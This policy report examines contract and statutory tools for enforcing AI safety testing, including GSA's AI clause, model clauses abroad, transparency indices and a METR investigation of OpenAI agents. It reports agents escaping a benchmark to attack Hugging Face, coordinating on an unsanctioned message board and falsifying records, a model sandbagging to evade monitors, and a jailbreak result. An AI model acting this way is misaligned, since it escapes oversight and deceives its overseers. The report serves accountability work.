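# Holding AI developers to account for weak or hidden safety testing: contract enforcement, termination for cause and statutory penalties

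## Background: how governments can act as buyer and as lawmaker

AI developers run safety tests to find out whether a model could cause serious harm or escape control. These include tests before the model is released to the public and tests while the company's own staff are already using it. Governments both buy AI models and write the laws that AI companies must follow. If a developer tests too little or hides what it tested, a government can respond as a customer, by enforcing or ending a contract, or as a lawmaker, by fining the company or taking it to court. A government can act against different companies in each role, and it needs different proof.

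### What safety testing consists of

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable of their day. Many of them run as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using a browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Developers of frontier models usually begin with a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level of danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the original edition, from August 2024, METR noted that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks. A model that comes near a threshold is supposed to get stronger protection against theft and tighter limits on its use.

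Someone then has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an example. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. After human-run and automated evaluations, Anthropic judged the model to be past CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and released the general version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

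Some tests do not settle whether a model is dangerous. In a simulated influence campaign, a variant of the same model without safeguards scored within the range of a danger threshold for manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to be informative and its targets were simulated people.

The results of a safety test depend heavily on how it is run. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a valid assessment needs testers who properly draw out what the model can do, the same protocol for every model, suitable controls and baselines, and careful statistics. A tester who prompts a model clumsily may conclude that it cannot do something it can. The model may also hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade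 its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as people intend, before its own staff may use a model of this class.

Developers do most safety testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and also engaged outside evaluators, including METR. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has also tested a few released models, such as DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models.

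The US government also tests AI models, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), by the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman, says CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reporting on its assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Tillipman cites, but the testing continued.

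Afterwards, outsiders rely mostly on the system card, a document published with a model that reports its tests, known risks and safeguards. Sometimes they can also read an outside evaluator's report. Anthropic's system card runs to more than 200 pages, but length does not guarantee that a reader can judge the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked model reports from spring 2025 against a reporting standard and found that all of them gave few examples of test material and little detail about the conditions under which testers drew out the model's abilities.

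### Opaque testing and lax testing

Suppose an invented developer, Veldane, publishes a safety framework promising to test every new model before release for the ability to break out of a sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it. The test takes six weeks and a rival is about to launch, so Veldane skips it and releases its model on schedule. Veldane includes only one line on the subject in the system card, stating that it evaluated the model in line with its framework. Two months later, a federal agency buys two years' use of the model for $30 million, under a contract in which Veldane states that it has carried out the tests its framework describes.

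Veldane's testing is lax, meaning it is missing, too weak for the risk, or done without the safeguards the developer said it used. It is also opaque, meaning the buyer, the regulator and the public cannot see the methods or results. Testing often has both problems, but it can have only one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers of the public version therefore cannot check the reasoning, but the redactions give them no basis for calling the underlying work poor. METR's staff, who saw the evidence, thought much of it was open to several plausible interpretations.

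In its review of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in February, METR (2026) could follow the company's argument but judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. A weak argument that risk is low does not prove that risk is high, but it is a failing of substance, and METR could find it only because it could read the argument.

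Lawmakers can address opaque testing with a duty to disclose. They don't have to decide what good testing is, because they can list what a developer must publish or hand over, and an official can check whether each item is there. To address lax testing, they need a standard of adequacy, which is much harder to write. It has to settle how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, how secure the sandbox must be, and which results should stop a release. Neither remedy solves both problems. A disclosure rule might make Veldane admit that it ran no escape test without making it run one. If a regulator orders more testing from a developer whose good work is hidden, the additional work will be hidden too.

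For some of the gravest risks, nobody yet knows what a standard of adequacy should require. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game the benchmarks. Cotra also considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, therefore wants far more evidence published first. Companies could then copy what works from one another, scientists outside the industry could debate the evidence on equal terms, and readers could judge the evaluators.

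This seems right about loss of control in general. It is less persuasive about a test that never took place, because no new science is needed to establish that Veldane didn't run it.

When tests are missing, a government can hold the developer to its own promise instead of a general standard. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying a model. The same passage allows OpenAI to redact or summarise results and safeguards where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. A government that enforces such a promise has to accept its exceptions too, and gets no more testing than the developer chose to offer.

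Some secrecy is also justified. Tillipman warns that a benchmark with public prompts and scoring rules "will be gamed almost immediately", and defends confidential tests but objects to confidential standards. A developer can show test materials to a regulator or a buyer in confidence, but everyone else still cannot see them. Evaluators' reports can be opaque in a similar way. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and that it made no redactions, which readers could not otherwise have known.

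When developers do publish system cards, critics respond quickly. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with a long commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). One part is headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

### The government as buyer

A breach is a failure to do what a contract requires. A remedy is what the law then allows the injured side, such as money or the right to end the contract. A government buyer can enforce only what its contract contains, and only against the company that signed it. If the contract did not include Veldane's statement about its tests, the agency would have a broken public promise but no obvious breach. If the agency had bought the model through a software reseller, its contract would be with the reseller rather than Veldane.

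Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) is largely about these limits. The rights available depend on who holds the contract, what type of agreement it is and how the model reaches its users. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies default clauses and a dispute procedure. Reports suggest that the Pentagon has made many of its AI deals as "other transaction" agreements, which that regulation doesn't cover, so their safeguards depend on what the parties negotiated.

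Public buyers also have less say over contract wording than their size suggests. Federal rules generally direct agencies buying commercial products toward the terms customary in the market, according to Lawfare's analysis of a draft AI clause from the General Services Administration. *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public purchasers, advises teams buying off-the-shelf AI to check how far the vendor's standard licence meets their needs. Teams have a real chance to write in their own requirements only when the system is customised or purpose-built.

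The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, whose work Jotwell reviews, questions the assumption that the public body sets the rules in such deals and the company accepts them. Sanchez-Graells also doubts that a purchasing office will police an AI system that its own organisation wants to use.

A government buyer can act without waiting for a legislature. California's governor did so on March 30, 2026, with an executive order that, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), uses the state's purchasing to oversee AI. A purchasing preference can also become a binding requirement. Tillipman gives the example of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a requirement for selling to them, and was eventually written into statute. Large contractors pass such requirements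 on to their suppliers, so a model developer may have to meet government terms without signing a government contract.

The federal government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and controls who can sell to it, so its roles as customer and lawmaker are harder to separate than they appear on paper. Tillipman worries that a test with a classified threshold could determine who sells to the government, with no good way for a company to contest the standard.

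### The government as lawmaker

A statute applies to every developer that meets its criteria, even one that never sells to the state. The leading examples for frontier models are California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. A developer that breaks such a law can face a civil penalty, which is money a court or regulator orders it to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Governments can seek civil penalties and injunctions under older, more general laws too, as the California Attorney General did in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI after the company's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

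A government acting as lawmaker has this reach, but it has to prove that a company violated a stated rule. An agency that has lost confidence in Veldane can let the contract run out and buy elsewhere, while a regulator who thinks Veldane careless must name a provision, show that it applied to the company at the time, and produce evidence of a violation. The outcome can depend on small differences in drafting. If the law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, the skipped test is a violation. If it only requires them to publish one, Veldane complied when it put its framework online, and the regulator has to look for another rule, perhaps a ban on misleading statements.

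### The enforcement chain

Whether it acts as buyer or lawmaker, a government needs the same things to hold a developer to account. The developer must have a duty, and the government must have evidence that the developer broke it, decide to act, and impose a sanction that survives challenge. The sanction must also affect what the next developer chooses to do. Veldane's contract creates the duty because the company stated in it that it had done the tests.

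Evidence is harder to get. The agency has only one reassuring line in a system card. Tillipman notes that agency purchasing teams generally lack the expertise and test environments to assess a cutting-edge model's cyber capabilities themselves. An outside evaluator would help only if it saw the right records. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, worked only from Anthropic's own risk report. The agency's best hope of getting evidence may be an employee who knows about the skipped test.

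Even if the agency finds out, its staff may by now depend on the model, and the officials who would have to complain may be the ones who chose it. If they complain anyway, Veldane will fight, and it can argue that "in line with" its framework left room for judgment, or that tests on an earlier model were close enough. Under ordinary federal contracts, the company can take such a dispute through a formal claims process, which Tillipman says settles matters months or years after the event.

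Some cases drop out at each of these steps. As a hypothetical example, if evidence surfaces in 30% of cases like Veldane's, officials act on half of those, and half of the resulting sanctions hold up, then a developer that skips a test has a 7.5% chance of facing a lasting sanction. The next developer with a rival about to launch will weigh that chance, and the size of the sanction, against a six-week delay. It may decide to run the test, or it may publish a vaguer framework that makes no promise about escape tests.

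## What AI contracts require on safety and what counts as a breach

The agency in the Veldane example had something to enforce because the company had stated in the contract that it ran its tests. In actual federal purchasing, the closest thing to a standard term on safety testing is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from. GSA published a draft of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026, a heavily revised draft in June, and the final text around the start of October. Most of the clause concerns who may use government data, and the drafts also dealt at length with political bias. An agency worried about weak safety testing therefore has to build its case from duties that GSA wrote mainly for other purposes.

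### The orders and memoranda behind the clause

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers agencies' own use of AI and requires the agency itself to test a system and write an impact assessment before relying on it for decisions with serious consequences for people. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directed agencies to put certain terms in AI contracts, and GSA issued its March draft under that memorandum, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

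The money remedy in the drafts comes from Executive Order 14319, which the president signed in July 2025. The order set two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. It also told agencies to charge vendors for decommissioning costs (the cost of removing an AI system and moving to another) if a vendor breached the contract and didn't fix the breach within a reasonable time. In December, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors, according to another law firm's alert, Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

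GSA released its first draft shortly after the government's public break with Anthropic (Burr, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). Industry criticized the draft heavily, and the June revision drew more than 75 comments. GSA then issued the final text as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking.

The clause became mandatory for new contracts within its scope on October 19. For older contracts, Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, lets contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, decide whether to add new terms. GSA's rules also require "appropriate consideration" for such a change, so the contractor would normally get something in return. An agency that bought its model in early 2026 may have none of the rights described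 below.

### Documents and notices

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a contractor to supply documents on request to show compliance. These included system cards or their equivalent, known limitations, performance metrics, and any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's risks or complete the impact assessment under M-25-21.

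That last item is broad and might reach a developer's test records. But the duty covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If an agency asked Veldane for the results of its escape test, Veldane could truthfully answer that it had none and would arguably have complied. That answer would still be very useful to an agency whose contract contained Veldane's statement that it had run the test. The draft named testing methods only where they served to detect breaches of the Unbiased AI Principles.

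In June GSA added a protection for trade secrets. Crowell reports that contractors would not have to disclose source code, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer could claim that its test prompts and transcripts are trade secrets, and sometimes it would have a fair case, since these materials can show how its staff draw out a model's abilities.

GSA cut the list of Unbiased AI Principles from the final clause, but contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request, according to *‘Hallelujah’*, a report for the news site FedScoop (Will, 2026). Contractors therefore have to look outside the clause for the standard they are supposed to test against.

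All three versions also require the contractor to warn the government when a change makes the product worse. Under the March draft, the contractor had seven days to report a change that materially weakened safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any harm found. The final text keeps the seven-day period. The technology blogger Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice can arrive after government staff have begun using the weakened model.

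That starting point makes a breach hard to prove, because the agency would have to show when the contractor knew, and a contractor that never measures its guardrails may never know. The duty also applies only when guardrails weaken, so Veldane would owe no notice if its model could already escape its sandbox on the day of delivery.

The final clause also requires a contractor to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a Wiley alert from October. This rule could alert an agency to a missed notice it would otherwise never hear about. It doesn't cover a skipped safety test unless the clause required the test.

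### The government's own tests

GSA's strongest safety provision lets the government do the testing. Under the March draft, the government could assess the system at any time with its own automated benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chose. The contractor had to provide tools for running them and had no right to see the questions or methods. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June revision required the government to reveal its methods only if it acted against the contractor on the grounds that the AI was biased. The final text keeps the right to test, though Zava notes that contractors now need only make best efforts to supply the tools.

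A poor score is not automatically a breach. The March draft did not define "safety" or set a pass mark, and it treated the results as something the government might share to help the contractor fix the product. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint to Will about another item on the list, saying that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An official can use a vague criterion to pressure a vendor, but will have trouble defending it in a dispute over whether the vendor broke the contract.

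The tests also cover only the product the agency has bought, set up as its users have it. They might show that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not what it could do if someone stripped out its safeguards. Developers check that on special versions that customers never see. The tests also can't show whether Veldane ran its escape test before release.

When a contractor retires a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old model and its successor for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one, so that agencies can test the replacement before they depend on it. The contractor often doesn't control the timing. If the model's maker decides to retire it, the final clause requires the contractor to pass on the maker's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access once the successor is available,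 according to Zava.

The government can also ask for a summary of an AI agent's recorded intermediate actions, which could reveal an attempt to get around a restriction during the agency's own work. GSA cautions in the clause that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

### Whether the model's maker has to comply

Many agencies buy AI from a reseller or an integrator, a company that builds a product around someone else's model. The safety terms in the agency's contract then bind the model's developer only through a flow-down clause, a term that the main contractor must impose on its suppliers.

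The March draft made the contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, including companies that weren't its subcontractors. In June GSA divided these companies into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and drafted a separate clause for each. The June version was the most promising for safety testing because it had a separate clause for the company that trains the model. The main contractor still had to secure compliance from AI companies that, as Pullin and colleagues observe, might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

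The chip maker Nvidia, which also publishes open models, objected. Its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA largely agreed, and in the final text the flow-down duties apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

Andrews's principle works badly for safety testing, though it makes sense for a clause about protecting data, since a company that never handles the data can't leak it. A developer runs its escape tests in its own laboratory, usually before the model handles any government data. If a reseller hosts Veldane's model on its own servers and Veldane never sees what federal staff type into it, Veldane may have no obligations under the clause. The reseller must make best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, but Veldane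 might not count as one.

### The remedies in each version

Under the March draft, the government could suspend use of the system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs only if the agency terminated the contract for cause (because the contractor breached it) and the breach was a failure to comply with the Unbiased AI Principles.

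Those principles required the system to answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty and avoid slanting its answers toward an ideology. They didn't cover dangerous capabilities, so a contractor could have owed the costs for a politically slanted model but nothing for a model that no one had tested for escape. The truthfulness principle wouldn't have covered false statements in a developer's system card either, because it applied only to the model's answers.

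The June revision held contractors to a stricter standard but gave them more procedural protection. It required them to "ensure" compliance with the principles, whereas the March version had required only "commercial efforts." Before charging decommissioning costs, the government now had to give specific written notice of the failure, disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding, and wait to see whether the contractor fixed the problem. The contracting officer also had to cap those costs in advance at a percentage of the contract's value. Crowell considered the notice and disclosure rules a meaningful improvement in due process for contractors. These procedural changes also brought the clause back into line with the executive order, which had called for a chance to cure from the start.

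By October, most of the principles were gone. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the old requirement was. To prove a breach, an agency now has to show that the contractor didn't make reasonable efforts, because a wrong or slanted answer isn't enough by itself.

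The other remedies also changed. The government can suspend use of the model "at any time", without the earlier reference to performance issues. GSA also capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. If Veldane's $30 million sale were a single order, it would owe at most $7.5 million for these costs. If the agency had split the purchase into four equal orders and terminated one, the cap would be $1.875 million.

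Neither draft imposed decommissioning costs for weak safety testing. Will writes that the cap in the final text applies "after a for-cause termination", which may mean that other breaches can now trigger the costs. The agency would still need to identify a contract term that Veldane had broken, and neither Will nor the Wiley alert lists safety testing among the duties in the final clause.

### What an agency could fall back on

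Suspension is the easiest tool to use because the agency doesn't have to prove wrongdoing. Whether the agency can also stop paying depends on the rest of the contract.

If the contract did not require the missing test, an agency that wants to terminate for cause could look for a smaller breach. For example, Veldane might have refused a valid request for documents, or found that an update had weakened its guardrails and not reported it for a month. Federal contracts for commercial products generally allow termination for cause when a contractor fails to comply with any of their terms, so the breach need not be about testing. But a tribunal may well be unsympathetic if an agency ends a $30 million contract over a late notice when its real complaint is about something the contract did not mention.

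Koses's memorandum contains a slower option: debarment, a formal ban on new government contracts. GSA staff must refer serious contract improprieties and performance deficiencies to the official who handles debarment. Deficiencies that persist, or that affect more than one contract, may justify considering a ban. But a performance deficiency is a failure to deliver what the contract required, so this option has the same gap.

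The agency's better fallback is to write its own testing requirement into the order before signing, or to insist on a statement like Veldane's. GSA's June draft made this harder to negotiate. The March draft let the agency and the contractor agree to revise several parts of the clause for a particular order, though not the paragraphs on documentation and government benchmarks. The June draft had no such provision, and Pullin and colleagues read it as requiring the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

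### Model clauses in Europe, Australia and American cities

The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which public buyers can attach to their contracts, come closer to imposing a real duty to test. The full version covers systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and follows the Act's requirements for them. The supplier must test the system before delivery, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and must cooperate when the buyer audits its compliance.

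A buyer could prove a breach of that duty much more easily than a breach of the GSA clause. But the thresholds have to suit the system's intended purpose. A recruitment tool that ranks women too low would fail them, but they weren't written to cover sandbox escapes. The clauses also leave liability to the main contract, so if a buyer attaches them and adds nothing else, the supplier has a clear duty but no stated consequence for breaching it.

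Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that distinguish suppliers using AI in other work from those selling AI systems. This avoids the problem GSA's contractors feared, that one set of terms would cover both a chatbot for federal staff and a consultant's drafting tool. As in Europe, the buyer adds selected clauses to a larger contract and must look to that contract for the right to terminate.

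The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local agencies that began in San José, pairs a template vendor agreement with a fact sheet on which the vendor describes its system, including its training data and measured performance. For a small city with no AI testers, the fact sheet may be more useful than an audit right, provided that the city makes the completed sheet part of the contract. A false statement about testing is then a breach of contract, like Veldane's. If the vendor leaves an entry blank, the city at least has a warning before it signs.

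### Writing a testing term that a buyer could enforce

Suppose the agency's lawyer first drafts the clause as "The contractor shall test for safety." Veldane, the contractor, could comply by having an engineer ask the model ten offensive questions. The clause doesn't specify which danger to test for, which version of the model to test or how much testing to do, and it doesn't require Veldane to show anyone the results.

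A replacement might read as follows, with the numbers chosen for illustration:

> (1) Before delivering the model or replacing it with another version, the Contractor shall run the tests in Schedule A on the version it will deliver, or obtain proof that the model's developer has run them. The tests cover escape from a sandbox, evasion of monitoring, and attacks on a simulated computer network. (2) The tester shall make at least 200 attempts at each test, using the tools, computing budget and prompting methods in Schedule A, with the model's refusal safeguards switched off. (3) At least 20 days before delivery, the Contractor shall give the Contracting Officer the model's version number, the test dates, the outcome of every attempt, the full log of every attempt in which the model succeeded, and a signed list of any departures from Schedule A. (4) If the model escapes the sandbox in any attempt,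 the Contractor shall not deliver it until the Contractor has added a safeguard, repeated the test with that safeguard in place, and recorded no escapes. (5) Failure to supply the evidence in item (3) is a breach, whatever the results would have been. If the Contractor does not supply it within 15 days of written notice, the Government may terminate the order for cause and recover reasonable decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the order's value.

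Under this term, the contracting officer would know something was wrong with Veldane's testing 20 days before delivery, when no file arrived. The officer would not need a leak, or an expert to judge whether the testing was good enough. If Veldane sends results from last year's model, the officer can tell from the version number. If it made 20 attempts instead of 200, it has to list the departure or sign a false statement.

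The 15 days are enough for a contractor that ran the tests and forgot to send the file, but not for Veldane to run a six-week test from scratch. An agency that would rather have the test done than terminate the contract could allow 50 days and refuse delivery in the meantime.

Paragraph 5 separates missing evidence from bad results because a missing file is much easier to prove, while results are open to dispute. If a model fails to escape in 200 independent attempts, the usual statistical bound puts its true escape rate below about 1.5% per attempt, with 95% confidence. At 1.5%, a thousand comparable runs would still produce about 15 escapes. The calculation also assumes that the model was not deliberately underperforming, which GPT-6 Astra could do. A contractor could therefore comply fully with paragraph 5 and still deliver a dangerous model.

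### What vendors object to

Vendors have not commented on this invented term, but their objections to GSA's June draft show what they would probably attack. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), the trade group asked GSA to describe its benchmarks when it signs a contract and to allow a defined period for fixing problems before termination. The term above does both, so vendors would have little reason to repeat those requests. Describing the benchmarks in advance risks the gaming that Tillipman warns of. The agency could reduce that risk by publishing the type of test and the scoring rules in Schedule A and keeping some of the individual tasks secret.

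The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control". It pointed out that most contractors use or adapt a model that someone else built, and that the maker's standard terms may rule out the cooperation GSA wanted. The coalition asked for a "commercially reasonable efforts" standard wherever a contractor needs information from the maker, and for a safe harbour from liability when the maker refuses to disclose proprietary information or change its terms.

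The complaint is fair for a small reseller that has no influence over a frontier developer. But applying the safe harbour to the testing term would remove the sanction just where the agency needs it. Veldane could refuse to share its test results, the reseller could cite the refusal, and neither would be in breach. A more sensible rule would let the reseller withdraw without penalty before delivery but forbid it to deliver a model without the evidence. The agency would lose a product but would not use an untested one.

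*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold the platform's owner responsible for everything another company's model does once customers are using it. That objection is strong against June's duty to "ensure" unbiased answers, but weaker against a duty to supply proof that specified tests took place, because the contractor isn't then guaranteeing how the model will behave.

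Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a separate difficulty. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties for their developers unworkable, and Nvidia warned that such developers might never receive government data or have any relationship with the government. But the contractor can download the weights and run the safety tests in Schedule A itself without the developer's permission, which it can't do with a closed model. The tests would cost money, which would be hardest on small contractors.

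Vendors would also resist handing over full logs, which might reveal trade secrets and working methods of attack. The agency could agree to inspect the logs on the developer's premises, as long as the contract set an inspection date and treated a refusal as a breach.

Some companies told GSA that they might sell to the government through other channels if GSA's terms differed too much from ordinary commercial practice. If an agency adds a strict testing term to its GSA order, the vendor could therefore offer the same model under another contract without that term.

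## How a government learns that safety testing was weak or hidden

If an agency buys Veldane's model without a testing term in the contract, Veldane doesn't have to deliver a test file, so the agency won't learn from a missing one that the escape test never took place. A regulator is in the same position because it has no contract with Veldane. Both have to find out what the company did in its own laboratory, and most of the people who know work there.

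### What developers publish

The safety framework and the system card, where an investigator would probably start, rarely expose a false statement on their own. They become excellent evidence of one once someone has records that contradict them. A reader can't tell from Veldane's line about evaluating its model "in line with" its framework whether anyone ran the test.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led team scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't fully comparable because the team changed some indicators and scored several companies for the first time. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute,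 those two companies shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the companies submitted their own reports and the team compiled the other six. The models the team scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now well out of date.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is more recent and more directly about testing. Its reviewers graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the areas.

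| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

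Eight of the nine did better on sharing information than on assessing risk, and Meta did equally badly on both. But reviewers can grade only the testing they know about, so a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would get a poor mark for risk assessment. A developer might also get a decent mark by describing a wide range of mediocre tests. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers, which are evidence of effort more than of quality. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

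In a finding that a government could use, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Once a developer has withdrawn a commitment, it is harder to catch the developer breaking it.

System cards are easier to count. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents and found agent-specific system cards for only four. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety test results. A missing card is easy to prove, and where a law requires one, its absence may itself be a violation. But Veldane would do quite well in such a count because it published a card, even though one sentence in it was untrue.

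### Tests by government institutes

A government can also test the model itself. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

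CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without the company's help because anyone can download it. CAISI could show that the safeguards were weak, but it could not tell from the scores whether DeepSeek had failed to test them or had tested them and released the model anyway. An agency that runs its own benchmarks under the GSA clause faces the same limit.

Government tests are probably most useful for checking developers' published claims. If Veldane reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and an institute finds 60% under the same conditions, Veldane needs to explain the difference. The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. And because officials told CAISI to pause its public reporting, an agency about to buy a model might never learn of a bad result.

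### METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents

Outside evaluators sometimes get to see what happened inside a company. The fullest public example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, but some of the agents broke into Hugging Face instead.

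OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and read the agents' messages to one another. They also received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. For the analysis, they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

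At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and gave it a much larger set. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. A regulator could use the same check to test whether a company has handed over everything, instead of taking the company's word for it.

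METR found that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had falsified records in more than 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials that were easy to spot.

Some of METR's findings bear directly on the quality of OpenAI's testing. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the way the task demands, and METR thought these impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also had a warning when agents gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26 and their activity caused an outage on July 4. It paused a number of evaluations, worked on the weakness and approved a restart on July 7. Agents were communicating again within a day. These dates would be more useful to a lawyer trying to prove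 lax testing than any score in a system card.

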